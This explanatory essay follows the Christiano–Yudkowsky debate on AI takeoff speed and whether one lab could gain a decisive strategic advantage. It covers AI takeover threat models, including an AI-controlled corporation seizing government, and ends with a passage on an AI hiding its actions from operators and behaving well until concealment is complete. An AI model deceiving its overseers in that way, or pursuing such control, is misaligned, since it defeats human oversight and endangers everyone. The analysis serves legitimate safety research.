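# Will frontier AI labs stay close in capability? Christiano and Yudkowsky on decisive leads

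## The 2021 exchange and what counts as a decisive lead

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI models and are known as frontier labs. People in AI safety have long asked whether these labs will stay close in capability as AI improves, because the answer affects who could end up in control of the technology. If several labs always have roughly equal systems, they may be able to check one another. If one pulls far enough ahead, that lab, or the AI it has built, might be able to overrule everyone else. Discussions often conflate the claims that the labs are close now, that they will stay close, and that closeness would prevent any one system from taking over. But the labs could be close now and not stay close, or they could stay close and one system could still take over.

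Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky hold two of the best-known positions on this question. Christiano led research at OpenAI on making language models do what people want, and founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned for two decades that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. He had debated an earlier version of this disagreement in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to arrive gradually, as industrialisation did.

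Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) prompted the later exchange. It argued that before anybody builds a very powerful AI, somebody will work out how to build a slightly worse one, which will already transform the world. On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section in a chat channel, typing his objections as he read. Christiano joined that evening and the two argued past midnight. They also tried to agree on a bet about the near future, but failed that night. In further sessions on 20 and 21 September, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra helped them look for the exact point of disagreement. MIRI published the logs in November and left them "deliberately highly unedited and raw", so they show people thinking aloud, sometimes irritably, and each man complaining that he could not follow the other's terms.

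### Slow and fast takeoff

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, blogger Scott Alexander's summary of the debate on Astral Codex Ten. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, far above anything on record for the world as a whole, so a slow takeoff is slow only compared with a fast one. In a fast takeoff, very powerful AI arrives before weaker AI has transformed the economy.

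Yudkowsky disliked using economic growth as the measure because he expected it to stay at around 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds, leaving no year of explosive growth to measure. Christiano was less certain than his role in the debate suggests. He told Alexander that he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

Takeoff speed matters to the question of leads because it affects how many parties are still competing when AI becomes dangerous. On Alexander's reading, a slow takeoff leaves the outcome to the usual political and economic competition among many actors, with nobody in charge, while a fast takeoff gives control to whoever has the first dangerous AI, if that AI can be controlled at all.

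Both men expected AI to speed up its own development through recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement makes the next one come sooner. The participants call a very rapid case "foom". Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come well before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky thought the gap might be a month, or an hour.

### Leads in time, in capability and in power

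A decisive strategic advantage is enough superiority over everyone else to take control of the world. A party that has one may still not take control, because it may be too cautious or too scrupulous to try, or may try and fail. Whether a given lead is large enough depends on what one measures.

A time lead is how long a rival needs to reach the capability that the leader has today. A capability lead is how much more the leader's AI can do than the rival's at the same moment. A power lead is what that advantage lets the leader do to others against their will. The atomic bomb shows how much these leads can differ. The United States tested one in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1949, a time lead of four years. During those years only the United States had the bomb, so its capability lead in nuclear weapons was total. Yet it had few bombs at first, and its monopoly did not give it control of the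 world.

Time leads and capability leads can also move in different directions. On 21 September Christiano sketched how AI might progress if AI and human researchers were perfect substitutes. In his sketch, AI output doubles about once a year for several years. Then AI takes over its own improvement, and the next doublings take 6 months, 3 months, and so on. He offered this as a limiting case, since he thought people and AI working together would probably outdo AI alone.

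The following calculation uses his doubling times, but neither man worked it through. After the takeover, output doubles in 6 months, then 3, then 1.5, and so on, and these times add up to 12 months. Output follows the curve C/r, where C is a constant and r is the number of months left until the curve goes to infinity. At the takeover, r is 12. It falls to 6 after the first of these doublings and 3 after the second, and output doubles each time r halves.

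If a rival follows the same path 4 months later, the leader's output is 2^(4/12), or 1.26, times the rival's throughout the yearly doublings. Once both are on the later curve, the rival's output is C/(r + 4), so the leader's output is (r + 4)/r times the rival's.

| Months left (r) | Leader's output (takeover = 1) | Advantage over a rival always 4 months behind | Lag that would hold the advantage at 1.5 |
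|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.5 times | 4 months |
| 4 | 3 | 2 times | 2 months |
| 1 | 12 | 5 times | about 2 weeks |
| 0.25 | 48 | 17 times | about 4 days |

In the third column, the rival never falls further behind in calendar time, but its output drops from near parity to a seventeenth of the leader's. In the last column, the leader's advantage stays constant because the rival's catch-up time shrinks in proportion to r. If the lag shrinks by a smaller factor than r, the advantage still grows. For example, it rises from 1.5 to 2 when the lag falls from 4 months to 1 and r falls from 8 to 1. To judge whether a lab four months behind today will stay close, one therefore has to know whether catching up will speed up as fast as progress does.

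Output cannot grow to infinity. Limits on chips, electricity and the time experiments take would slow its growth well before the bottom row of the table. Once the leader's output levels off, a rival 4 months behind catches up 4 months later. What the leader can do in the meantime depends on how much power its lead gives it, which cannot be determined from output ratios.

Cotra later took up that question in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, where she wrote that a country six months ahead in AI would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if those six months translated into a lead of centuries in weapons technology. Whether the lead would grow that large depends on takeoff speed. On the fast view she describes, AI that fully automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, then takes only months, weeks or even days to produce technology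 that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the feedback loop also needs machines to automate the physical work behind AI, such as making chips, so the same transformation takes years and other people can see it coming. A six-month lead would therefore give a country much less of an advantage if takeoff is slow.

The definition also makes a decisive lead harder to achieve because it compares the leader with "everyone else" together. A leader with five times the output of each of ten rivals has only half their combined output. People usually compare only the first lab with the second, which leaves out the other rivals.

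### Kokotajlo's argument and the flaw he found in it

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage even in a slow takeoff. One might object that no single project is likely to out-innovate the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo accepted, for the sake of argument, a slogan he had heard from Christiano, that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He put the chance that one project would still get a decisive advantage under those conditions at 30 percent or more.

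Kokotajlo began with military history. New iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane could shoot down planes built thirty years earlier until it ran out of ammunition. He concluded from cases like these that, several times in the past three centuries, one state could have conquered the whole world as it stood thirty years before. He reasoned that if everything goes 10 to 100 times faster during takeoff, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough.

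To show how a project could get that far ahead, he used a simple model. Each project makes innovations at some rate and either publishes or hoards them. Every project can use the public innovations plus its own hoard, so the project with the largest hoard has the most to work with, even though the others combined innovate faster. If it hoards slightly faster than they do, its lead grows. He then argued that leaks and spying would not speed up 10 to 100 times just because technology did, and that investors would fund a leading project for years without profit. He noted that DeepMind was then losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year.

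In the scenario that closes the essay, a one-year lead narrows to six months, which Kokotajlo equates with 15 to 150 years of Industrial Revolution progress. But at 10 to 100 times the speed, six months equals 5 to 50 years, and the lower end is well short of the thirty he needs. The thirty-year figure is also based on great powers. One reader objected that an AI project spending a billion dollars a year was about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, or some seventeen doublings from matching it, and that a lead large enough for an empire may not be enough for a company. Kokotajlo replied with the example of Cortés, who ruled Mexico within three years of landing there with a tiny force. The example is a fair reply about what can happen, but it is little evidence of how often it does.

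Kokotajlo found the more serious problem himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he wrote that he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in clock time. If a project is 100 ideas ahead in a field that produces 100 ideas a year, it has a one-year lead. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 ideas give it a lead of about five weeks.

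He explained the point with two identical cars that enter a highway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This represents the case where every project hoards all its ideas, like the rival in the table who is always 4 months late. If only 10 percent of the leader's new ideas come from inside and the other 90 percent are public, it is as though a strong wind blew on both cars equally and supplied 90 percent of their acceleration. The distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. Kokotajlo concluded that a project that produces only a small part of general progress would find it almost as hard to keep a three-year lead through a slow takeoff as to stretch a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

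He withdrew the argument but did not adopt the opposite view. He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably suffice and that leads of this size are fairly common, but he no longer thought that a project could easily keep one. He also thought that takeoff might be lopsided, and that it would probably be enough if 30 percent of the strategically relevant research happened inside a single corporation when a takeoff of several years began. He gave no derivation for the 30 percent, so it is best read as a hunch. But it is the right quantity to ask about, because the example of two cars on a still day differs from that of two cars in the wind in the share of progress that a leader makes and keeps to itself.

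Kokotajlo and Christiano also turned out to disagree less than it had seemed. Christiano had told him that a major world power might well pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily; his doubts were about companies. Kokotajlo replied that small entities often gain control of large ones. He imagined a corporation, probably already taken over by its own AI, gaining control of the US government through lobbying, activism and some skulduggery rather than by fighting it.

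### How rivals catch up

If labs' progress depends on shared knowledge, the second-placed lab's prospects depend on how that knowledge spreads and whether the leader can stop it. Knowledge spreads most easily through publication, which is also the easiest route for the leader to close. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff but keep reading what everyone else publishes.

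It is harder to stop people from taking what they know elsewhere. England tried to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled blueprints and expertise past customs officials. Kokotajlo thought AI labs could keep their secrets more easily, because a whole economy leaks far more than one company does. Staff can also move to the leading lab, since a lab known to be ahead can more easily attract talent and money.

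Theft has a mixed record as a way to catch up. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Human agents take years to rise through an organisation, however fast technology advances. Readers of the 2019 essay disagreed over whether a thief could learn to use stolen code within a few months. But a thief who copies a finished model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run the model without understanding how it was trained. Better security is the obvious defence against both kinds of theft.

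The newest channel is distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one and requires no break-in. Labs routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but a competitor can also distill them and gain capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) extended the accusation to six companies. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said it had significantly shortened their development times.

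Both accounts come from parties with a stake in the matter, and the agencies' summary gives no figure for the time saved. The agencies also date DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but list Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, among the copied models. The general mechanism is not in doubt, however. It is also the channel most likely to speed up along with AI, because software can do the querying and much of the training, and a rival can start on the day a new model goes on sale.

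The agencies recommend that labs counter this by looking for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, sharing what they find with one another, and subtly altering the answers they give to suspected copiers so that the copies turn out worse. A lab could go further and keep its best model for its own use, since nobody can distill a model they cannot query. A lab whose AI had taken over its own improvement would have strong reasons to do this, but it would lose revenue. Christiano told Kokotajlo in 2019 that a project that refuses to sell will have less to spend on computing power than rivals that do sell, and will fall behind them. Kokotajlo thought that investors, a rich parent company or a government could make up the lost revenue for the few years that mattered.

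## Does heavy investment keep rivals level?

Christiano's case against a runaway lead rests mainly on money and competition. It has four steps:

1. Powerful AI promises enormous returns, so many well-funded competitors will pursue it.
2. Where many people have already searched, they have found the easy gains, so a single new idea rarely moves the best existing system far.
3. The technology that matters most will therefore improve in many small steps, which rivals can match.
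4. So it is hard for anyone to pull far ahead.

In a discussion with Yudkowsky on 14 September, Christiano said that pulling ahead is hard once firms invest hundreds of billions of dollars, but still possible. He would also move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, presumably because a newcomer could then outspend all earlier efforts.

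*Takeoff speeds* supports the first step with an investor's calculation. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that would merely transform the world, because its owner would have had six months of enormous profits. Similarly, a rival could have spent less, earlier, to gain a large military advantage and seize the leader's project. Yudkowsky objected that this argument assumes both that owners can control the AI they build and that half the effort produces roughly half the result.

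On the second step, he imagined an AI system that does nothing useful until its builders learn one trick, such as batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a neural network in a workable range. Christiano expected this to happen all the time to individual projects, but not to the best system in the world, whose builders have already made the easy improvements.

In follow-up talks among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Christiano reduced the argument to two beliefs: useful technology generally takes a lot of work, and bigger returns draw more people. He thought either belief would support his conclusion. Yudkowsky agreed that things often take a lot of work, but he said the conclusion also requires that several parties each spend something like $10 billion before anyone spends $100 billion, and that the $10 billion already buys a lot. Yudkowsky is right about the logic, because if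 a technology takes a lot of work and only one party pays for it, that party gets a long lead. Whether rivals stay level therefore depends on whether bigger returns draw more people, which was the belief Christiano was slightly less sure of.

### Innovation and industry

In a discussion with Christiano and Cotra on 21 September, Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano disagreed because one of them was thinking of an innovation and the other of an industry. Christiano agreed. An innovation is a new thing that a few people get working, such as the first aeroplane. In an industry, many firms with large budgets add small improvements, and performance rises steadily, as it has with computer chips. Christiano thought that innovations seldom have much effect at first because they start out crude, and that they turn into industries on the way to becoming important.

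Christiano believed that AI was already well into this change. AlexNet, a neural network that beat other image-recognition programs by a wide margin in 2012, was an innovation. But by 2021 companies were raising tens of billions of dollars, and a typical new idea helped about as much as making the model modestly bigger. In the later talks, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described Christiano as believing that the field already has nearly all the basic insights it needs and must now do the painstaking work of scaling up, and Yudkowsky as believing that large insights are still missing.

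When the discussion with Yudkowsky and Cotra continued on 24 September, Christiano proposed a way to tell who was right. He said that he would soon be surprised by any clever idea that helped more than quadrupling the computing power. Yudkowsky asked about the transformer, the 2017 network design on which today's language models are based. Christiano doubted that it had helped that much, then checked the original paper and found a gain equivalent to about 100 times the computing power for English–German translation and about 10 times for English–French. He accepted this as evidence against his view, though he still expected such gains to shrink as the field grew. He said his picture would be badly wrong if teams of 10 or 20 people were still getting hundredfold gains when AI was about to transform the world.

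The transformer also shows that a big jump doesn't always produce a big lead. Google researchers published the design, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. If Google had kept it secret, OpenAI would have had to find it independently or do without. Christiano's argument is about the size of discoveries, but the lead also depends on how much the discoverer keeps to itself, as in Kokotajlo's model.

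### Secrets that investors miss

Yudkowsky's main reply was that investors overlook things. He borrowed the word "secret" from the investor Peter Thiel, who uses it for a discoverable and very valuable fact that few people know or believe. In his commentary of 15 September, after his first debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky wrote that Christiano's argument assumes a world without such secrets, where everyone with money knows which path leads to powerful AI and how profitable it will be. He thought a field can receive vast sums while investors neglect the decisive path. Somebody could then spend $1 billion on that path before anyone else had spent $100 million, and the money invested elsewhere in the field would not keep rivals level.

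Yudkowsky gave examples of investors and governments failing to act on what they could have known. Nobody had vaccine factories ready when Covid-19 arrived, although they would have been immensely valuable. In September 2021, shares connected with the Chinese property developer Evergrande fell sharply over troubles he had read about weeks before. He asked why investment in AI should be early and smooth if financial markets react late. Christiano pointed out that the wider market had moved only a few percent. The example is also weak because a long lead requires one investor to act before the others, and it suggests that they can all be late together.

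Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, raised Thiel's own record in the later talks with Christiano and colleagues. Thiel had made a great deal of money as an investor, but he had backed many start-ups with grand plans for physical technology, and Karnofsky did not think any had come close to fulfilling them. This suggests that world-changing secrets are hard to find, even for somebody who believes in them and can pay for the search, but it is weaker evidence about whether they exist.

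Some people still argue that a decisive advance could come from outside the main line of AI research. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes expects a far more powerful kind of AI, needing far less computing power than today's, to emerge suddenly into an unprepared world. One reader replied that much of Christiano's argument applies to new kinds of AI too. The reader expects somebody with a much bigger cluster of chips to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. This reply holds only if somebody with a big cluster takes up the new approach early, which Yudkowsky doubts.

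### Go, flight and the atomic bomb

Yudkowsky's favourite recent example was AlphaGo, the program with which the lab DeepMind beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. On 20 and 21 September, Christiano and colleagues tried to work out how far ahead of its time AlphaGo was. Go programs had improved by about one "stone" (a unit of playing strength) a year since 1980. The best programs of 2012 played like strong amateurs, and an early AlphaGo was four or five stones better some four years later, which was roughly on trend.

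The bigger jump, about eight more stones, came in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which Christiano calls AlphaZero. Allowing for its extra computing power, he first put it six years ahead of schedule, then five because DeepMind's tests probably overstated its strength. When Yudkowsky questioned the use of stones, Christiano repeated the calculation in Elo, the rating system used in chess. The new program was about 3,200 points above the 2012 one. At the earlier pace of 200 points a year, that was 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. Correcting for hardware and inflated ratings reduced this to between seven and nine years. His final best guess was ten years, double his lower estimate from stones.

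Christiano explained AlphaGo's jump by how little anyone had invested in Go. Individual programmers had set the standard until a large lab arrived with far more people and computing power. He concluded that Yudkowsky must be assuming that people will neglect the problem of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, as they had neglected Go. Yudkowsky replied that people always come up with such explanations after the event. Skilled forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20 percent chance of beating Lee, and Yudkowsky had not disagreed.

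Christiano's explanation fits the facts, but it also shows why total spending is a poor guide. Companies were investing billions in software at the time, as Yudkowsky noted, yet no other team of DeepMind's size and resources was building anything like AlphaGo. Applying the argument therefore requires knowing how much rivals are spending on the approach that turns out to matter. DeepMind was also ten years ahead of trend, but its lead in time was shorter than that. It published its method in October 2017, and by May 2018 Facebook had released a program based on that work that beat leading professionals.

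The two sides disagreed about which part of the Wright Flyer's story resembles powerful AI. Yudkowsky compared powerful AI to the first flight. Earlier machines did not fly, and spending on trains and ships neither produced one that did nor helped people predict it. Cotra set out Christiano's alternative in the talks with Christiano and colleagues. The first flight corresponds to AlexNet, and AI is now in the decades when engineers turned a barely flying machine into the airliner. Christiano expects smooth progress in things that many people are trying to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, but not in the height a machine can fly when almost nobody is trying to make one fly.

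The right comparison for AI leads depends on how useful the first working version is. The Wright brothers' Flyer was nearly useless as transport, so others had years to build better aircraft before aircraft mattered much. If the first AI capable of giving its developer a decisive lead were equally crude, rivals would have time to catch up. But Rob Bensinger of MIRI pointed out that how crude a prototype is depends on the technology's physical properties, and one cannot infer those of AI from the Wright brothers' experience.

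The atomic bomb is the hardest case for Christiano's view. He called it the outer limit of what he found plausible, with somebody spending $100 billion for a chance at a decisive strategic advantage. He thought most technologies, including trains, cars, semiconductors and solar panels, developed quite differently. Even the bomb took years and tens of billions of today's dollars, and he thought it needed a few more years and tens of billions more to significantly improve destruction per dollar. He also thought it was no coincidence that the bomb came from a country that was practically outspending the rest of the world on weapons.

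He then corrected himself. The United States accounted for only about 35 percent of world spending on munitions, and the Manhattan Project for a couple of percent of munitions spending. The correction weakens his case. Other countries together spent more on weapons than the United States did, and the war gave them every reason to want a decisive one, yet the United States still had a monopoly on the bomb for four years. Its rivals invested heavily in weapons but fell behind because they put too little of that money into the bomb. But the project was far too large for a small group outside the mainstream of a field to have carried out unnoticed. The bomb is therefore a better example of how a great power could pull ahead than of how a start-up could.

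### A second coincidence, or an undiscovered fact

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the economics of advanced AI, put Christiano's point in terms of probability in a discussion with Christiano and colleagues. When thousands or millions of people contribute to a technology, their individual luck tends to average out, and he saw the same pattern in computer science. He expected progress to accelerate wildly once AI began to improve AI. But he thought a huge leap in algorithms at the same time, with no cruder predecessors, would be a "separate, additional miracle", which made the two together much less likely than the acceleration alone.

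If such leaps are as rare as Shulman says, the penalty for the leap itself is fair. But the timing may not be a coincidence. Yudkowsky thinks the leap makes self-improvement possible, so the two would naturally occur together.

Bensinger questioned whether the history of other technologies bears on the matter, since the lengths of bridges and ships do not determine whether some undiscovered algorithm can reason like a scientist on modest hardware. In the later talks with Christiano and colleagues, he added that even a perfectly efficient market can fail to anticipate an undiscovered fact. He imagined an alien telling somebody in 1800 that new physics would one day make it possible to destroy a city with a single bomb. No one could have learned from the markets of 1800 whether one scientist in a basement could build it or whether it would take a nation, as it did, because that depended on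 nuclear physics.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, defended the use of history. He argued that if new discoveries very rarely have a large immediate effect in other fields, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows it. He compared this to guessing whether a stranger keeps a fake skeleton at home. He would start with a low probability because few people do, then raise it if he learned that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. For a sudden jump in AI he would start at about 5 percent, and he had not learned anything that called for a much higher figure. Karnofsky similarly worried that if he gave such a jump more than 5 percent merely because it depended on unknown physical facts, he would have to give as much to countless start-ups that promise to revolutionise their industries.

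Bensinger thought that general intelligence should be treated as a special case because humans had used it to take over the world. He could understand someone giving a world like Yudkowsky's a 25 percent chance, but not someone getting down to 5 percent from the efficiency of markets alone. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, which is higher than both figures, so Bensinger's objection applies more to Christiano's description of Yudkowsky's models as "bonkers" than to his forecast.

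### If the race is crowded

In the commentary that follows his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky granted that the decisive path might not be a secret. It might extend work that had already made some people rich and attracted dozens of others. He thought it a bit less likely, but still possible, that the path would be what everyone was already rushing to pursue, having correctly seen where to go next.

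Yudkowsky doubted that competition among many companies would keep them level. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was ahead of its competitors in 2021, and Intel had been ahead before that, although rivals were investing billions. He later added that he had heard Steve Jobs could not find anyone 90 percent as good as himself to take over Apple, despite having billions of people to choose from and almost unlimited money to offer. Christiano did not think that differences between people had much to do with progress in AI.

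Shulman answered Christiano and colleagues with a more useful comparison, drawn from data on incomes, market shares and past innovations. These data show how rare it is to be extreme on several traits at once, as Jobs was. Although Shulman was a critic of Yudkowsky's view, he expected from this kind of data that the most advanced technology would be months to a few years ahead of its followers, with a few leading firms and often one clearly dominant. He did not expect the leader to be able to rest for years while others innovated. Competition might limit the lead to a few months, but if progress sped up as in Christiano's own sketch, a few months could still become a large capability lead.

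Yudkowsky thought that everybody would die even if the race stayed crowded. He expected no lab to know how to make a very powerful AI safe. If one lab saw the danger and stopped, another with much the same technology would go ahead. On this view, close rivals make matters worse because all of them have to hold back to prevent the disaster. Christiano also worried about AI that people cannot control, and said this worry had almost nothing to do with the speed of takeoff.

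## Can crossing a threshold put one project out of reach?

Yudkowsky thought two labs could have nearly the same technology and still end up far apart in power. Technology gives an AI its thinking ability, and thinking ability lets it affect the world. If either step contains a threshold, a small gain in the technology produces a very large gain in what the AI can do. In his 14 September debate with Christiano, he asked where to find the company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10 percent of Amazon's value. He also couldn't think of a cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin with all but one of its ideas and carried a tenth as many transactions.

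A rival close behind will soon cross the same threshold, so the first project to cross it gains a lasting lead only if it advances very far in the meantime or stops the rival from crossing. Yudkowsky described thresholds in how general an AI's abilities are, in whether its self-improvement can sustain itself, and in situations where almost succeeding is worth nothing.

### Humans and chimpanzees

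Yudkowsky's main example was human evolution. He said that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of humans' "brain tech" but less than 10 percent of their impact. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, and those same brains could later build nuclear power plants. Because evolution adds only a few genes at a time, he concluded that a fairly small change to a mind can make a huge range of problems solvable at once. AI developers might stumble on such a change before their narrower systems have transformed the economy.

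Christiano had answered this in *Takeoff speeds*. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for being useful, so usefulness could jump when the ancestors of humans changed in some other way. Developers do select for usefulness, so if generality is valuable, they will accept a slower or more expensive system to get a weak form of it early.

This reply gives an ordinary reason for the jump, so the chimpanzee case is weaker evidence that AI will jump too. But it doesn't show that generality comes in small steps. Developers can't choose a halfway design if none exists or if they haven't found it. In a comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, one reader accepted that evolution had probably found simple, powerful changes, and asked whether people building AI would really overlook such changes.

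In the September talks with colleagues, Christiano guessed that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in brain size or number of neurons. Chimpanzees are already very clever for animals, and brains had been growing faster and faster in both primates and birds, so whatever made larger brains worthwhile seemed to long predate humans. Yudkowsky objected that elephant brains are three to four times as heavy as ours. If size were enough, he thought, large dinosaurs should have become intelligent first, because a big brain would have used a smaller share of their energy. He inferred that the ancestors of humans had better algorithms.

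Cotra pointed out that this is an argument for better algorithms in humans than in dinosaurs, and that Yudkowsky had not yet given one for a major innovation between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his model did not require such an innovation in the same way, though he still expected many genetic changes to brain circuits. The concession matters because his 95 percent figure is about chimpanzees. If brain size explains most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans, there would still be a threshold, since a brain about three times as large went with an enormous difference in impact. But a rival could cross it by buying more chips, without finding a missing idea.

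When Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed this again on 4 November, Yudkowsky said that human evolution looked like one corporation winning the race with no competitors. Christiano granted that the outcome was more like Yudkowsky's picture of AI than his own, but said the competitors were tens of millions of years behind, a reasonable gap at the pace of evolution. Companies, unlike species, can also copy each other, raise money and hire large numbers of people. Christiano added that a year of software progress might be worth about as much as doubling the hardware. At that rate, a lab two years behind could keep up by using four times as many chips, if more chips can make up for what it has not yet discovered.

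Yudkowsky argued in a debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo that complicated systems often have thresholds, and that people imagine a smooth history for AI because they don't yet know the details. Ngo answered by suggesting another reason why the human threshold was so sharp. Humans had no other intelligent species to learn culture from, and he thought they would have developed more gradually if they had. AI, by contrast, is being developed among people who can do whatever it cannot, which he said should smooth out its impact. Yudkowsky partly agreed, and said that something like this was one reason he expected AI to have little effect on world output until it could bypass the human economy.

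EfficientZero was a small test of the two sides' expectations that November. The program, built by university researchers, had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. Yudkowsky first thought this might falsify Christiano's view. But an outside estimate put the efficiency gain at about fourfold, and Christiano estimated that the two previous years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold. DeepMind then published similar work, so the university team had not left the large lab behind. Yudkowsky conceded the point but noted that even jerky progress looks smooth in most weeks.

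He also said that the size of an improvement was not his main worry. He was drafting a story in which one lab publishes a technique that looks like a 20 percent improvement. Another lab finds that the technique lets an AI learn continuously as it runs, which the AI could not do before, and the end of the world begins there. The story shows how a threshold could matter even in a field full of small advances. But the technique is public, so the second lab's lead would last only until other labs saw what they could do with it.

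### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear pile, the simplest kind of reactor, to explain why it might go from mediocre to great so quickly. Each neutron in a pile can split an atom and release more neutrons. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each one in this generation. The reaction grows if the factor is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Yudkowsky said only that the difference between 0.999 and 1.001 is huge, but its size is easy to calculate. After 10,000 generations, activity falls to about 0.00005 of its starting level with a factor of 0.999, and rises to about 22,000 times that level with a factor of 1.001. Two projects whose AIs differed by 0.2 percent in the equivalent factor for self-improvement could therefore end up with one AI that stalls without help and another that keeps improving by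 itself.

These figures count generations but don't measure how long each one lasts. Ten thousand generations would take more than 800 years if an AI needed a month to make each slightly better successor, but less than three hours if it needed a second. At a factor of 1.001, the activity would take almost 700 generations to double. An AI barely past the threshold could improve so slowly that a rival with a better design overtakes it.

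The comparison also leaves out human researchers, who keep adding ideas to AI much as an outside source can keep adding neutrons to a pile. The last column below shows the effect of adding one new unit in every generation.

| Multiplication factor | Activity after 10,000 generations, left alone | Activity after 10,000 generations, with one new unit each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | almost nothing | 10 |
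| 0.99 | almost nothing | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.00005 | 1,000 |
| 1.001 | 22,000 | 22 million |

An AI with a factor of 0.9 stalls when left alone, but it multiplies what its researchers put in by ten. At 0.99, the multiplier is a hundred. The lab, investors and competitors would all notice this well before the AI could sustain its own improvement, which supports Ngo's point that people smooth out thresholds by filling the gaps. However, the jump between the last two rows is still very large, and we can't calculate from these factors whether AI would take ten years or ten days to go from 0.9 to 1.001. Yudkowsky noted that the first working pile, built in Chicago in 1942, was also almost critical an hour before it became critical.

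### Would a slower explosion come first?

Christiano's main reply was that if some AI could improve itself explosively in a day, then years earlier there was one that could do it in a month, and that earlier AI would have done so first. He later suggested asking how long any given AI would need, and guessed that this time halves every year. At that rate, going from two years to two hours, a factor of almost 9,000, would take about 13 years, and going from a month to a day would take about five.

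His guess also implies how long the first explosion would last. Waiting for a better AI lets a project finish sooner as long as each month of waiting cuts the time needed by more than a month. With yearly halving, that stops being true when the time needed is down to about 17 months, so the first project to finish would be one that started around then. A two-hour explosion could come first only if the time needed were halving about every 80 minutes when it began, or if nobody had started a slower one. Yudkowsky also thought the disagreement was about how fast the time needed would fall. He accepted that an AI that needed two years would come before one that needed two hours, but not that it would clearly come more than two years before.

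If the explosion takes 17 months, a lab four months behind has time to start its own, copy the leader or ask a government to step in. So if Christiano is right, one project is much less likely to win before anyone else notices. But the labs may not still be level at the end, because in his own sketch of accelerating doublings, a fixed lag of a few months becomes a large capability lead. A later essay, *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, grants that AI may improve gradually and predictably, but still predicts a jump to superintelligence afterwards.

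Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano thought that GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, could improve itself explosively, however long it ran. Cotra suggested that both accepted that AI would at some point become able to do so in a finite time. Yudkowsky expected that time to be fairly short from the start, while Christiano expected it to be long at first and then keep falling. Christiano said this was probably their main disagreement.

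Her diagnosis explains why they found it so hard to agree on a bet. An AI that would need a thousand years to transform itself looks just like one that never could, and nobody has a reason to run it and find out. Christiano said that nobody was building such a system because it would be too slow to be useful. The two forecasts start to differ only when the time needed has fallen to a few years, and by then AI would already be a big help to its developers.

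On 5 November, Yudkowsky said he expected general intelligence to start working once enough pieces came together. Progress might then be slow by his standards for a while, with people still pushing it along, before it built on itself quickly as human progress had. A slow start would give rivals more warning than an explosion that takes an hour, though he did not say how much.

Christiano also thought a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or couldn't for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then suddenly started. He guessed that each year of delay would halve the length of the explosion, so starting five years late would cut it from 17 months to about 16 days. Such a delay is less likely to happen by accident now that labs use AI in their research. But a long ban on this use could have the same effect, and whoever broke it first would gain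 the advantage.

### When almost succeeding is worth nothing

Yudkowsky also thought that the world contains thresholds, even where an AI's abilities rise smoothly. His most important example was concealment. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators will not act against them, because they would catch it. It can act once it can hide everything. Until then it behaves well, and the operators may take its caution as a sign that it is safe.

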